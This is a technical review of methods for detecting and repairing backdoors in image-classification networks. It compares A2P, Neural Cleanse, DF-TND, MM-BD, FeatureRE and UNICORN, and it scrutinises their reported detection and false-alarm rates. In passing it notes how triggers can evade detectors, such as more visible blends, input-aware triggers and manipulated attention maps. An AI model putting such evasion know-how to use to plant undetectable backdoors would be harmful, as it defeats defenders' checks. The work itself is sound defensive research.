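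*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared Grad-CAM maps with and without the trigger, a small square, in a backdoored traffic-sign network. On clean pictures, the maps showed little response for either the true class or the target class. When the trigger was added, the target-class map lay on it, and the same happened with a trigger reconstructed by Neural Cleanse. These were visual judgements about a few example pictures from one network, but they suggest that Grad-CAM maps of clean pictures do not show where the trigger goes.

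Research on vision transformers reports a similar contrast in attention weights. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) finds that attention is highly concentrated on patch triggers and more spread out in clean pictures. *DetectViT* (2026) also looks at blended triggers and finds that some attention heads (the network's parallel attention units) cover nearly all the tiles that carry the trigger, while others concentrate on the most noticeable of those tiles. Both papers aim to recognise triggered pictures while a model is in use, so they can rely on a trigger being present.

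A2P's gradient can point towards the backdoor only if the probe has begun to activate it. The formula for the gradient shows why. For a picture whose correct class is y, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

∇loss = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i

The sum is over the wrong classes, p_i is the probability of class i, and ∇z_i shows how each pixel affects that class's logit. Each wrong class influences the gradient in proportion to its probability, so if the target class has almost no probability, the pixels that would activate the backdoor barely show up in the gradient.

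Suppose the picture shows a cat, the target is "aeroplane", and the model gives the clean picture a probability of 0.97 for "cat", 0.025 for "dog" and 0.005 for "aeroplane". The target then has 17% of the probability given to the wrong classes. If a probe changes the three probabilities to 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70, the target's share rises to 74%, and the gradient mostly shows which pixels move the prediction from "cat" towards "aeroplane".

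This can happen because the first version of the paper computes the gradient on the probed picture, not the clean one. But the first probe is a weak change to the whole picture. It suits blended triggers, which A2P can often detect at that stage without choosing a smaller region. The region matters for patch triggers, but in the pilot experiments patch models hardly responded to a whole-picture probe at 8/255, twice A2P's starting budget.

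The first choice of pixels may therefore be largely unrelated to the patch. If A2P chose pixels at random, it would keep on average eight of the 16 pixels of a 4 × 4 patch after the first halving, four after the second and two after the third. Most of the patch's pixels will survive only if their gradients are somewhat larger than average. That difference may be enough to start a cycle in which a larger budget partly activates the backdoor and the next gradient is more concentrated on the patch. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the final regions overlap with the real trigger, which would test this explanation.

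These maps can miss much of the trigger even when it is present. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) tested seven explanation methods on backdoored ImageNet models with square triggers, and six failed to highlight the whole trigger. They divided the area shared by the highlighted region and the trigger by the total area the two cover, so a score of 1 is a perfect match. For one architecture, VGG-16, the average score was between 0.27 and 0.54 for plain gradients and between 0.17 and 0.42 for Grad-CAM.

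Finding only part of the trigger can still be useful. When Lin and colleagues restored the original pixels in the area found by plain gradients, the VGG-16 model returned to the correct class for 73% of pictures with a 20 × 20 trigger in the corner, but only 24% with a 60 × 60 trigger there. A2P does not need to cover the whole trigger either, but it has to compute its gradient without the real trigger.

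Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) examine the gradient of each class separately in *NeuronInspect*, a detector that also uses only clean pictures. It is difficult to get a heat map that points to the trigger from a clean picture, so they compute a map of each class's logit, which shows the target's pixels even when the target's probability is tiny. They expect the target class's map to have a small total, be smooth and look much the same for every picture, and they combine these properties into one score per class.

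On GTSRB, NeuronInspect identified the target in all 20 tests with patches from 6 × 6 to 14 × 14 pixels, with anomaly indices between 3.04 and 4.03, compared with 1.34 for the clean model. With a translucent trigger over the whole picture, the index was 2.24, just above the threshold of 2. Clean pictures therefore contain some information about the trigger. But in one of these tests, neither the total nor the smoothness was enough on its own, and similarity between pictures also flagged two harmless classes. NeuronInspect also weighted the three properties differently on MNIST and GTSRB, so a defender might have to tune the weights for each task.

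All of these maps are also reliable only if the attacker has not interfered with them. Baniecki and Biecek (2023) document in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* that an attacker can train a model to produce misleading attention maps without reducing its accuracy.

### Tests of the two choices

Wang and colleagues tested the region selection and the budget schedule separately, using 40 models with BadNets backdoors and 40 clean models. Attention-guided regions detected backdoors better than random regions, and A2P's adaptive budget worked better than adding a fixed amount to the budget or multiplying it by a constant at each stage. The paper plots these results but doesn't state the values. With 40 backdoored models, a detection rate of 90% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a small difference between two curves could be due to chance.

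According to the first version of the paper, the region test used backdoored ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a white 4 × 4 square as the trigger. Choosing pixels by their gradients gave better detection in the early stages and kept the fooling rate higher as the region shrank. The paper attributes the better detection to the higher fooling rate.

This explanation would work even if attention did not find the trigger, because any pixels with large gradients help fool the model, whether or not they are related to the backdoor. Random selection is also a weak comparison for a patch because, in the first version, it chooses each pixel independently, which gives scattered dots instead of a connected area. When 16 random pixels remain out of 1,024, there is a 78% chance that none of them is in a given 4 × 4 patch. Comparing against small, randomly placed squares would have been more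 informative, because some of them would cover most of the patch.

Both tests used only patches. For blends and other triggers that cover the whole picture, they say little about whether the smaller regions help.

### The first version doubled the budget

The first version called the method Adaptive Perturbation Generation (APG). APG starts with the whole picture and a budget of 8/255, twice A2P's starting budget. It then shrinks the region to 25% of the picture, and after that gradually to 1% or less. The budget doubles at each stage until it reaches the full range of a pixel. APG does not adjust the budget to the fooling rate.

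The paper's formula sets each new budget to the larger of 1 and twice the old budget, which would raise the budget to its maximum at the second stage. The text describes gradual doubling up to 1, so the formula should take the smaller value instead.

APG doubles the budget each time it cuts the region to a quarter. That is too little for random pixels, which would need four times the budget under the rule that Godfrey and colleagues found. Choosing pixels by their gradients makes up some of the difference. In the normal-distribution calculation above, a quarter of the pixels chosen this way would need 1.9 times the budget, so doubling would be about right at that stage.

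In the APG tests, doubling the budget at each stage worked better than adding a constant amount. In the later A2P tests, the adaptive schedule in turn beat multiplying by a constant factor. Its main practical advantage is that it adapts to the model. If half the pixels are still enough to fool the model on nearly every picture, A2P can leave the budget almost unchanged, whereas APG would double it and might make other wrong classes reachable.

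### A step size that does not fit large budgets

With the reported PGD steps, a probe that starts from the clean picture can change a pixel by at most about 10/255, which is a problem for the later stages. According to the table above, A2P would reach this limit at 128 pixels, even on the pixels with the largest gradients. At 16 pixels, it would need a budget of about 74/255 but could use only 10/255.

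The paper does not mention larger steps for larger budgets. Moving a pixel across its full range in 40 steps requires steps of at least 0.025, which is 25 times the reported 0.001. Starting from a random point within the budget could change a pixel a lot, but it would not solve the problem, because the 40 steps could then correct the pixel's value by only about 10/255.

Godfrey and colleagues also found that some standard step sizes left the effective budget significantly below the nominal one, and they adjusted the step to each budget and region. Croce and Hein list the fixed step size as a weakness of standard PGD. Their version starts with a step of twice the budget and halves it when progress stalls. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) sets each step to a quarter of the budget and calls this consistent with common practice. With 40 steps, that rule would easily let a pixel reach the limit.

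The pilot experiments suggest that Wang and colleagues used larger steps at least some of the time. They saw a clear difference between whole-picture budgets of 8/255 and 32/255, but with the reported steps, a budget of 32/255 would have acted like one of 10/255. Patch models also kept responding more strongly as the budget rose to 64/255. Most likely, the team used the 0.001 step only for small budgets. Anyone who implements A2P from the paper would have to choose the other step sizes.

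### One run for all classes

Because A2P's probes are untargeted, a single run on the clean pictures produces a score for every class. With the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, Neural Cleanse needs 200 searches, and PT-RED, which searches each ordered pair of classes, would need 39,800.

On 32 × 32 pictures, A2P probes the whole picture once and each of six smaller sizes up to three times. That is at most 19 probes, if the three tries at each size include the first one, regardless of the number of classes. At 40 steps per probe, this takes up to 760 gradient computations per picture. Checking a backdoored model can take much less time because A2P stops at the first outlier, while on a clean model it normally goes through every stage.

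APG's creators measured the speed on ten ResNet-18 models per dataset, half of them backdoored. These figures are pictures processed per second on the same graphics card:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | GTSRB (43 classes) | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 5.76 | 3.38 | 0.38 |
| DF-TND | 1.04 | 1.23 | 0.36 |
| APG | 10.85 | 12.32 | 10.19 |

APG is about twice as fast as Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 and 27 times as fast on Tiny-ImageNet. Its time per picture hardly changes with the number of classes, but its total time grows with that number if the defender uses a fixed number of pictures per class. At 40 per class, the 400 pictures for CIFAR-10 would take 37 seconds at this rate, and the 8,000 for Tiny-ImageNet would take 13 minutes. A2P's times could differ, because it may probe the same region several times to adjust the budget.

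Untargeted probing requires fewer probes, but it can miss a target class that a targeted probe would reach, as happened in the WaNet model that Abad and colleagues tested. A defender could run A2P's stages with a targeted probe for each class, but this would multiply the number of probes by the number of classes. It would also require a different test, because a strong enough targeted probe can reach any class even in a clean model.

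## How well does adaptive probing do against detectors tuned to known attacks?

Wang and colleagues compared A2P with Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small mask that sends images to one class, and DF-TND, which stimulates hidden neurons and looks for a class whose score rises sharply. On each of three datasets, A2P's average detection rate was 12 to 15 percentage points above the better of the two. But A2P missed most of the input-aware backdoors, and the published results do not include how often it flags clean models.

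### The main test

Wang and colleagues tested A2P on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet. For every attack on every dataset, they trained 60 backdoored and 60 clean models, split evenly among ResNet-18, VGG19, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-V2. They gave each backdoored model one random target class and poisoned 10% of its training images. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on average. A2P probed 40 clean images from each class to check a model.

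The triggers were white squares of two sizes, blends at transparencies of 0.95 and 0.9, WaNet's warp and the input-aware triggers. Each cell below gives the detection rates in per cent for Neural Cleanse, DF-TND and A2P, in that order:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 90 / 98 / 97 | 100 / 100 / 98 | 63 / 78 / 73 |
| Large patch | 73 / 92 / 93 | 92 / 90 / 93 | 18 / 42 / 48 |
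| Blend, transparency 0.95 | 58 / 57 / 98 | 93 / 58 / 100 | 80 / 52 / 98 |
| Blend, transparency 0.9 | 97 / 58 / 98 | 92 / 62 / 100 | 97 / 50 / 100 |
| WaNet | 87 / 67 / 90 | 40 / 63 / 88 | 72 / 68 / 78 |
| Input-aware | 20 / 43 / 37 | 67 / 60 / 74 | 7 / 18 / 13 |
| Average | 70.8 / 69.2 / 85.6 | 80.6 / 72.2 / 92.3 | 56.1 / 51.4 / 68.6 |

A2P does best on blended triggers, where it missed at most one model in 60. Its first probe, a weak change to the whole picture, already resembles such a trigger. DF-TND did better on small patches, by one model on CIFAR-10, one on GTSRB and three on Tiny-ImageNet.

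Large patches on Tiny-ImageNet were difficult for all three detectors. A2P found 29 of the 60 backdoored models, and Neural Cleanse found 11. Neural Cleanse's AUROC there was 0.40, below the 0.5 of random guessing, so it tended to rate clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

Input-aware triggers were the other weak point. A2P computes a separate perturbation for each picture, so it does not need a pattern that works on all of them. But the input-aware attack also trains the classifier to ignore triggers made for other pictures, so a rough imitation may not activate the backdoor. Mu and colleagues found that adversarial pictures resembled triggered ones less closely for the input-aware attack than for WaNet, which fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues say only that triggers made for each picture are a strong form of attack.

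### Where the lead comes from

A2P's largest gain over Neural Cleanse comes from a different attack on each dataset. On CIFAR-10 it is the fainter blend (98% against 58%), on GTSRB it is WaNet (88% against 40%), and on Tiny-ImageNet it is the large patch (48% against 18%). So no single weakness in Neural Cleanse explains A2P's advantage. Neural Cleanse found 87% of the WaNet backdoors on CIFAR-10, although Nguyen and Tran designed WaNet to evade it.

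The average counts patch and blend attacks twice each. Weighting the four attack families equally lowers all the averages, but A2P still leads Neural Cleanse by 11 to 16 points.

A defender who knew which of the two older detectors worked better against each attack would have found 79% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10, 84% on GTSRB and 64% on Tiny-ImageNet. A2P's averages are still four to eight percentage points higher. Rejecting a model when either older detector flags it might find more, because the two may miss different models, but it would also combine their false alarms.

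Wang and colleagues' term "unforeseen" fits some of the attacks better than others. Four of the six are patches or blends, the types used in their pilot experiments on CIFAR-10. The other two, WaNet and the input-aware attack, are a better test of how A2P handles triggers its designers did not study first. On those two together, A2P detected 63% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10, 81% on GTSRB and 46% on Tiny-ImageNet. It still beat both older detectors, but it led DF-TND by only 2.5 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

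The AUROC allows a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the detection thresholds, which Wang and colleagues do not report for the older detectors. A2P's AUROC is higher than Neural Cleanse's for all 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and higher than DF-TND's for all except the three with small patches. In the input-aware test on CIFAR-10, DF-TND found more backdoored models than A2P (26 against 22) but had a lower AUROC (0.68 against 0.83), so its threshold was probably looser.

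The AUROC also helps explain A2P's misses. For input-aware triggers on GTSRB, it was 0.97, so A2P ranked nearly all the backdoored models above the clean ones, and a lower threshold would have caught more than 74% of them with few false positives. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was 0.69, so no threshold would have worked well.

### The missing false-alarm rate

The "detection accuracy" in the table is most likely the share of backdoored models that each detector flagged, so the table gives no false-alarm rates. Every figure corresponds to a whole number of models out of 60 except A2P's 74.0% for input-aware triggers on GTSRB. That figure would match 37 out of 50, so that test may have used fewer models.

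The A2P evaluation takes parts of its set-up from *AEVA* (2021), in which Guo, Li and Liu present a detector that uses only a model's predictions. They count a backdoored model as correctly identified only if the detector flags the target class and no other. If Wang and colleagues did the same, some of A2P's misses may be models that a defender would have rejected anyway, because A2P flagged the wrong class or flagged another class along with the target.

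Guo, Li and Liu also report results for clean models separately, which the A2P table does not. Their detector correctly identified 95.4% of clean models on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, so its false-alarm rates were 4.6% and 0.8%.

A2P's published figures do at least set an upper limit on its false-alarm rate. Suppose that the chosen threshold gives a detection rate D and a false-alarm rate F. The curve behind the AUROC never falls, so it is no higher than D to the left of F and no higher than 1 to the right. The area under it is then at most F × D + (1 − F), which means that

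F ≤ (1 − AUROC) / (1 − D)

On CIFAR-10, input-aware triggers give the lowest upper limit on the false-alarm rate, (1 − 0.830) / (1 − 0.367), or 27%. WaNet gives the lowest limits on the other two datasets, 9% on GTSRB and 33% on Tiny-ImageNet. These calculations assume that "accuracy" means the plain detection rate and that both figures in each calculation come from the same scores. The true false-alarm rates could be close to zero, but A2P could also be flagging a quarter of clean CIFAR-10 models.

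Wang and colleagues cite an overall AUROC of 0.958 as reassurance about clean models, but that figure is the average for CIFAR-10 alone. The averages for GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet are 0.991 and 0.868, and the average across all three datasets is 0.939. The only direct results for clean models are curves from tests of A2P's region selection and budget schedule, which used 40 clean ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10.

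*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most do not discuss what the defence does to a clean model, and that papers use different names for the same measurements.

### A different threshold for each dataset

A2P's threshold for the anomaly index rises with the number of classes, from 3.5 on CIFAR-10 to 10 on Tiny-ImageNet, but in both versions of the paper, Wang and colleagues give no formula and don't say which models they used to choose the values. If they used the same models they tested A2P on, the detection rates are somewhat too high.

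Some increase is necessary, because more classes give more chances for a false alarm. Repeated testing adds to this, since A2P tests a model up to seven times. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 2%, the threshold T would have to satisfy

Φ(T)^(7K) = 0.98

where K is the number of classes and Φ(T) is the probability that a normally distributed score lies less than T standard deviations above the average. This assumes that the scores of clean classes are normal and independent:

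| Dataset | Classes | Threshold from the formula | A2P's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 4.2 | 10.0 |

The close match on CIFAR-10 is partly luck. With only ten classes, the median absolute deviation is a rough estimate, so a threshold of 3.5 would flag more than 2% of clean models even if the scores were normal. On the other two datasets, the number of classes and the repeated tests explain only a small part of the increase. The most likely reason for the rest is that clean models on these datasets have a few classes that attract far more mistakes than a normal distribution predicts. On GTSRB, for example, several speed-limit signs look alike.

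A defender with a new dataset would have to guess the threshold. A2P's three thresholds rise by about five for every tenfold increase in the number of classes, which would suggest roughly 8.5 for 100 classes and between 13 and 14 for 1,000. But three values are weak evidence for a trend, and how similar the classes are probably matters as much as how many there are.

The usual way to set a threshold is to test it on models known to be backdoored or clean. Guo, Li and Liu did this on a separate set of models, and the same threshold of 4 worked for datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes. Their detector computes a different score, so the value would not carry over directly to A2P, but it shows that a threshold doesn't always have to rise with the number of classes.

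The network design can matter as well. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, found that the fixed thresholds of three older detectors, including Neural Cleanse, were no longer the best choice when the combination of network and dataset changed. They therefore retuned each threshold for every combination, using models they had trained for the purpose. A2P used one threshold per dataset, shared by all four network designs. A defender who has only the suspect model and a few clean pictures cannot do either kind of tuning.

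### Larger patches and stronger blends

Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the patch, training 24 ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 for each of several white squares from 2 × 2 to 14 × 14 pixels. Neural Cleanse's detection rate fell sharply once the square was larger than 12 × 12. DF-TND's rate held up better but stayed below A2P's. A2P's rate was never below 62.5%, a low it apparently reached with the 14 × 14 square, which covers 19% of the picture.

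The 62.5% detection rate for the largest square is 15 models out of 24, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 79%. A2P is more stable across trigger sizes than Neural Cleanse, but its drop in detection is too large to be chance, even though the paper concludes that it is "stable". In the main test, A2P found 58 of 60 small-patch models on CIFAR-10, or 97%. If its true detection rate were the same for the largest square, it would almost never find as few as 15 out of 24.

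The experiment is too small to show where the decline begins. Reliably distinguishing a 90% detection rate from a 75% one takes about 100 models for each size.

The detector in *AEVA* found at least 71.7% of backdoors on Tiny-ImageNet when the trigger was smaller than 14 × 14 pixels, but it failed on large triggers. Tiny-ImageNet pictures are 64 × 64 pixels, so a 14 × 14 trigger covers less than 5% of the picture. A2P works on patches that cover a much larger share.

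The transparency test used blends from 0.7 to 0.95, again with 24 ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 for each setting. Neural Cleanse and DF-TND did worse at both ends of the range. A2P's lowest detection rate was 66.7% (16 of 24), with a confidence interval of about 47% to 82%.

This low point probably comes from one of the more visible blends. In the main test, A2P missed only one of 60 CIFAR-10 models at a transparency of 0.95 and one at 0.9, and at that rate it would hardly ever miss eight out of 24. A2P's schedule may explain why more visible blends are harder to detect. At a transparency of 0.7, the trigger can change a pixel by up to 77/255, about 19 times the 4/255 budget of A2P's whole-picture probe. A backdoor trained with such a strong pattern may not respond to that weak probe, and the later, stronger probes cover only part of the picture.

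If that is right, an attacker could evade A2P more often by making a blended trigger more visible, but people would also be more likely to notice it. Chen and colleagues could already see their cartoon plainly at a transparency of 0.8.

### Several triggers and fewer pictures

In another test, Wang and colleagues altered random pixels in a 3 × 3 area at up to four corners of each image. A2P's detection rate stayed at 97.5% or higher as the number of altered corners grew. A2P should be well suited to triggers split across corners, because the pixels it keeps do not have to be adjacent. Four areas cover at most 36 pixels, about as many as A2P changes in its second-to-last stage.

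This test concerns several patterns in one picture, which is a different problem from a backdoor with several target classes. An outlier test becomes less reliable when many classes are unusual, and the A2P paper does not report how well its method works in that case. Guo, Li and Liu did test their own detector against multiple target classes on CIFAR-10. It identified at least 78.3% of backdoored models with fewer than three target classes but had trouble with three or more.

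A2P needs fewer clean pictures than the 40 per class used in the main test. At 40 per class, a defender needs 400 labelled pictures for CIFAR-10, 1,720 for GTSRB and 8,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. With five per class, which would be 1,000 pictures for Tiny-ImageNet, A2P still detected at least 90% of the backdoored models. The paper again gives no false-alarm rate for this test. Class totals are less regular in a smaller sample, so a threshold that suits 40 pictures per class may not suit five.

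### Repairing a flagged model

A defender who has no other model to use may want to repair a flagged one. A2P's probes can stand in for the trigger in a repair method from the Neural Cleanse paper, in which Wang and colleagues made models unlearn a trigger they had reconstructed. In the retraining test described earlier, repairing models this way cut the attack success rate to 2% or less for both patches and blends.

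The repaired models lost some accuracy on clean pictures:

| Added to the pictures during retraining | Accuracy, BadNets models | Accuracy, blend models |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Nothing | 92.2% | 93.1% |
| Random noise | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| A2P's probes | 91.4% | 90.5% |
| The attacker's trigger | 91.3% | 91.0% |

The probes reduced accuracy about as much as the real trigger did. A defender might accept a loss of two or three percentage points on every model, flagged or not, which would make the false-alarm rate matter less. But the retraining used 5,000 labelled pictures, which is 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set and more than twelve times as many as the detection test needed. A2P was meant for defenders with fewer labelled pictures than that.

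Patches and blends are also the triggers A2P detects best on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues did not try the repair on the input-aware attack, where the probes often fail to reveal the backdoor. Retraining on probes that do not activate a backdoor would presumably do little to remove it.

### Were the other detectors strong enough?

DF-TND is a slightly odd choice for comparison with A2P, because DL-TND would have been a closer match. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) introduced DF-TND for defenders without clean pictures and DL-TND for those with a few per class, which A2P also uses. In the original test, on 85 backdoored and 85 clean networks, DL-TND used at most five pictures per class and had an AUROC of nearly 1 on every dataset. The triggers were simple dots, crosses and triangles, plus watermarks on larger photographs, so DL-TND might have done much worse on warps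 and input-aware triggers.

Wang and colleagues did not include the detector from *AEVA* either. On Tiny-ImageNet, that detector identified 96.7% of models backdoored with 4 × 4 patches, while A2P identified 73% of those with small patches. On CIFAR-10, A2P did better, with 97% to the AEVA detector's 86.7%. The two studies used different models, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a specialized detector can still be the better choice for small patches in a task with many classes.

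Yu and colleagues reran both of A2P's competitors in 2026 on the same three datasets, also with 10% poisoning. They tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and seven on Tiny-ImageNet. The false-alarm rates are in brackets:

| Detector and study | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, A2P paper | 71% | 81% | 56% |
| Neural Cleanse, Yu and colleagues | 53% (18%) | 54% (13%) | 70% (16%) |
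| DF-TND, A2P paper | 69% | 72% | 51% |
| DF-TND, Yu and colleagues | 20% (5%) | 21% (9%) | 27% (2%) |

Except for Neural Cleanse on Tiny-ImageNet, the older detectors did better in the A2P paper than in the later study by Yu and colleagues, so A2P's lead is unlikely to come from careless use of its competitors. Part of the difference arises because Yu and colleagues included more of the kinds of attack that Neural Cleanse does not look for. They also started DF-TND from random noise, whereas Wang and colleagues had clean images and may have used them. Without false-alarm rates from the A2P paper, we also can't rule out that looser thresholds raised its detection rates.

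Yu and colleagues did not test A2P, and no other group appears to have published a rerun of it. The bibliography dblp lists the A2P paper, *Adaptive Perturbation Generation for Multiple Backdoors Detection*, only as a 2022 preprint. A2P's developers promised to release the code once the paper was published, but no public release appears to have followed. About 80% of the papers Abad and colleagues reviewed come with code. For their own experiments, they chose only defences with public code that runs, which would have excluded A2P.

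*ABDP*, by Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, provides some outside support for the general idea. It also uses untargeted adversarial attacks to detect a backdoor and identify its target class, then trains a clean model from the contaminated dataset. But it is a separate method for a defender who holds the training data, so it does not test A2P's sequence of regions and budgets.

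## What other detectors avoid assuming a trigger type?

A2P handles unknown triggers by trying several kinds of perturbation on the image. Other detectors look for changes the backdoor made to the network. A backdoored network learns to give the target class a high score when the trigger is present, whatever the trigger looks like, and this learning leaves traces in the scores, hidden features and weights. A detector that measures these traces doesn't have to assume the trigger is a patch or a blend, but it usually has other requirements, such as clean reference models or a strongly learned backdoor.

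### MM-BD: one class with an unusually large lead

MM-BD measures how far one class can get ahead of all the others. The margin of class c on an input x is its logit minus the highest logit of any other class:

margin(c, x) = g_c(x) − max g_k(x), over all k ≠ c

For each class, MM-BD searches for the input with the largest margin. It starts from 30 random sets of pixel values, adjusts each set step by step to raise the margin while keeping the values between 0 and 1, and records the largest margin it reaches. The input it finds need not look like a real picture or like the trigger. The search requires the network's weights but no images.

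The MM-BD paper explains why the target class should have the largest margin. The ordinary features of a class vary a lot, since birds, for example, come in many species and poses. A trigger is much the same in every poisoned picture and has to override everything else there, so the network overfits to it. This raises the target's logit and lowers the others.

A linear classifier, with g_c(x) = w_c · x, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that after training, every training picture has a margin of at least τ for its label. Take a clean picture x from source class s, and the same picture with an additive trigger v and the label t:

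w_s · x − w_t · x ≥ τ

w_t · (x + v) − w_s · (x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves

w_t · v − w_s · v ≥ 2τ

If τ is 5, the classifier scores "cat" at least 5 higher than "aeroplane" on the clean picture of a cat, and "aeroplane" at least 5 higher than "cat" on the triggered picture. The trigger must therefore shift the difference between the two scores by at least 10, whereas an ordinary training picture is only guaranteed a margin of 5.

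This argument compares two lower bounds, so it does not prove that the target class will stand out. Even for clean classes, the search can find inputs with far larger margins than any training image. With a single source class, the bound also does not cover the target's lead over the remaining classes.

To decide whether the largest score is suspicious, MM-BD sets it aside and fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the other K − 1 scores. It then computes the same kind of p-value as PT-RED, but with one score per class instead of one per pair:

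p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1)

Here H(r_max) is the fitted probability that a clean class scores no more than the largest score, and the limit for p is again 0.05. With ten classes, p is below this limit when fewer than about 0.6% of clean scores would exceed r_max, and with 200 classes, when fewer than about 0.03% would. The rule thus adjusts to the number of classes, while A2P uses a separate hand-picked threshold for each dataset.

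In theory, the rule wrongly flags 5% of clean models. In the tests, it flagged four of 30 clean models on CIFAR-10, three of 30 on GTSRB, none of 30 on CIFAR-100, and none of ten on Tiny-ImageNet. Chance could explain the higher numbers, but the rule may also be biased toward flagging clean models. Any model's highest score looks more unusual when the fitted distribution leaves it out, and nine scores are very few for estimating how rare extreme values are.

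The A2P paper mistakenly describes MM-BD as a detector for patches only. MM-BD's search does not refer to patches, and an earlier title of its paper already called the method universal. In the CIFAR-10 comparison described above, MM-BD detected at least 77% of the backdoored models for every additive, patch and blended trigger. It also detected all ten models with WaNet backdoors and eight of ten with input-aware ones. A2P detected 90% of WaNet backdoors and 37% of input-aware ones on CIFAR-10, though on different models. MM-BD's tests on these two types may be more recent than the A2P paper.

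MM-BD works better when the network has learned the trigger well. Wang and colleagues tested it on clean-label attacks, in which the attacker puts the trigger only on pictures of the target class and leaves their labels correct. MM-BD flagged one of ten models when the trigger worked 11% of the time, six at 65%, eight at 88% and all ten at 94%. Missing a backdoor matters less if it rarely works, but one that works 65% of the time is still dangerous.

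A clean class can also have a large margin if its pictures share a very regular feature or if it has far more training pictures than the others. Wang and colleagues call the first case an intrinsic backdoor and consider it an open problem. They suspect intrinsic backdoors explain the weaker results on three-dimensional point clouds, where MM-BD flagged seven of ten backdoored models and two of ten clean ones.

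The same idea can also be used to repair a model. Wang and colleagues cap every neuron's activation and lower the caps as far as they can without hurting accuracy on clean pictures. With 20 clean pictures per class, this cut the success rate of BadNets patches with nine source classes from 99.9% to 1.8%. It did nothing against the chessboard pattern, which still worked 99.5% of the time, because that trigger hardly raises individual activations above normal. MM-BD still detects most chessboard backdoors, so a large margin does not require unusually active neurons.

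### Searching for the trigger's effect on the features

MM-BD identifies the target class but does not reconstruct the trigger, so a defender does not learn what to watch for. Trigger inversion can supply this if it does not assume a fixed pattern in the pixels. FeatureRE, from *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, instead looks for a fixed pattern in the network's features.

A trigger is supposed to work whatever else the picture shows. So when the trigger is present, some features must take particular values, and the classifier must predict the target class regardless of the other features. Wang and colleagues write the first requirement as m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t, where a is the list of features, the mask m selects the relevant ones, and t contains their required values. The feature lists that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, a flat surface in many dimensions.

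They checked this on CIFAR-10 networks with six kinds of backdoor, including patches, WaNet's warp and input-aware triggers. They looked at the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each backdoor. Most triggered pictures activated these neurons to a similar degree, even when each picture had a different trigger, while clean pictures did not.

FeatureRE splits the network into a part A, which turns a picture into features, and a part B, which turns features into class scores. It also trains a trigger function F, a second network that takes a picture and returns an altered one. For each pair of source and target classes, it solves this problem:

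minimise, over F and m, the loss of B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t) for the target class

where a = A(x) and t = the average of m ⊙ A(F(x)) over the clean pictures x, subject to

- ‖F(x) − x‖ ≤ τ₁
- standard deviation of m ⊙ A(F(x)) ≤ τ₂
- ‖m‖ ≤ τ₃

The loss is low if copying a few trigger features into a clean picture's features makes B output the target class. The first limit keeps the altered picture close to the original, the second keeps the selected features about the same in every altered picture, and the third keeps the number of selected features small. FeatureRE alternates between updating F and m. It flags the model if the resulting backdoor makes it classify more than 80% of pictures as the target class.

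FeatureRE's average detection accuracy was 93% across seven attacks and four datasets. To repair a flagged model, Wang and colleagues reverse the sign of the selected features, which reduced the average attack success rate to 0.26% with ten clean pictures per class. The method makes no assumption about patches, but by setting the limit τ₁ it still assumes that the trigger changes the picture only slightly, which could exclude a large opaque patch.

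The same group generalised the formula for a patch in a later method. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, let the search choose the space in which the trigger is a fixed pattern:

x̃ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t)

The function φ converts the picture into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the ordinary formula for a patch or blend. For WaNet, φ would have to produce a representation in which the warp looks like a fixed change. UNICORN trains one network to act as φ and another to act as φ⁻¹, and it optimizes the mask and pattern along with them.

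Such a flexible search needs further limits, so UNICORN requires the mask to be small and the altered picture to look like the original. It also takes the suspected trigger features from one picture, combines them with the remaining features of a different picture, and checks that the model still chooses the target class. By default, the trigger features can make up at most 10% of the total.

In tests with eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, UNICORN's reconstructed triggers worked 95.6% of the time on average. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US research programme about backdoor detection, cites this figure and calls UNICORN "a robust solution". But the figure covers only backdoored models, so it is not a detection rate. A flexible enough transformation might also send a clean model's pictures to a chosen class, and the figure does not show how often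 that happens.

BTI-DBF, which Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, proposed, starts from the ordinary features because the defender has clean pictures that show them. It first looks for a mask m such that the selected features are enough to recognise the correct class y and the remaining ones are not:

minimise loss(B(A(x) ⊙ m), y) − loss(B(A(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y)

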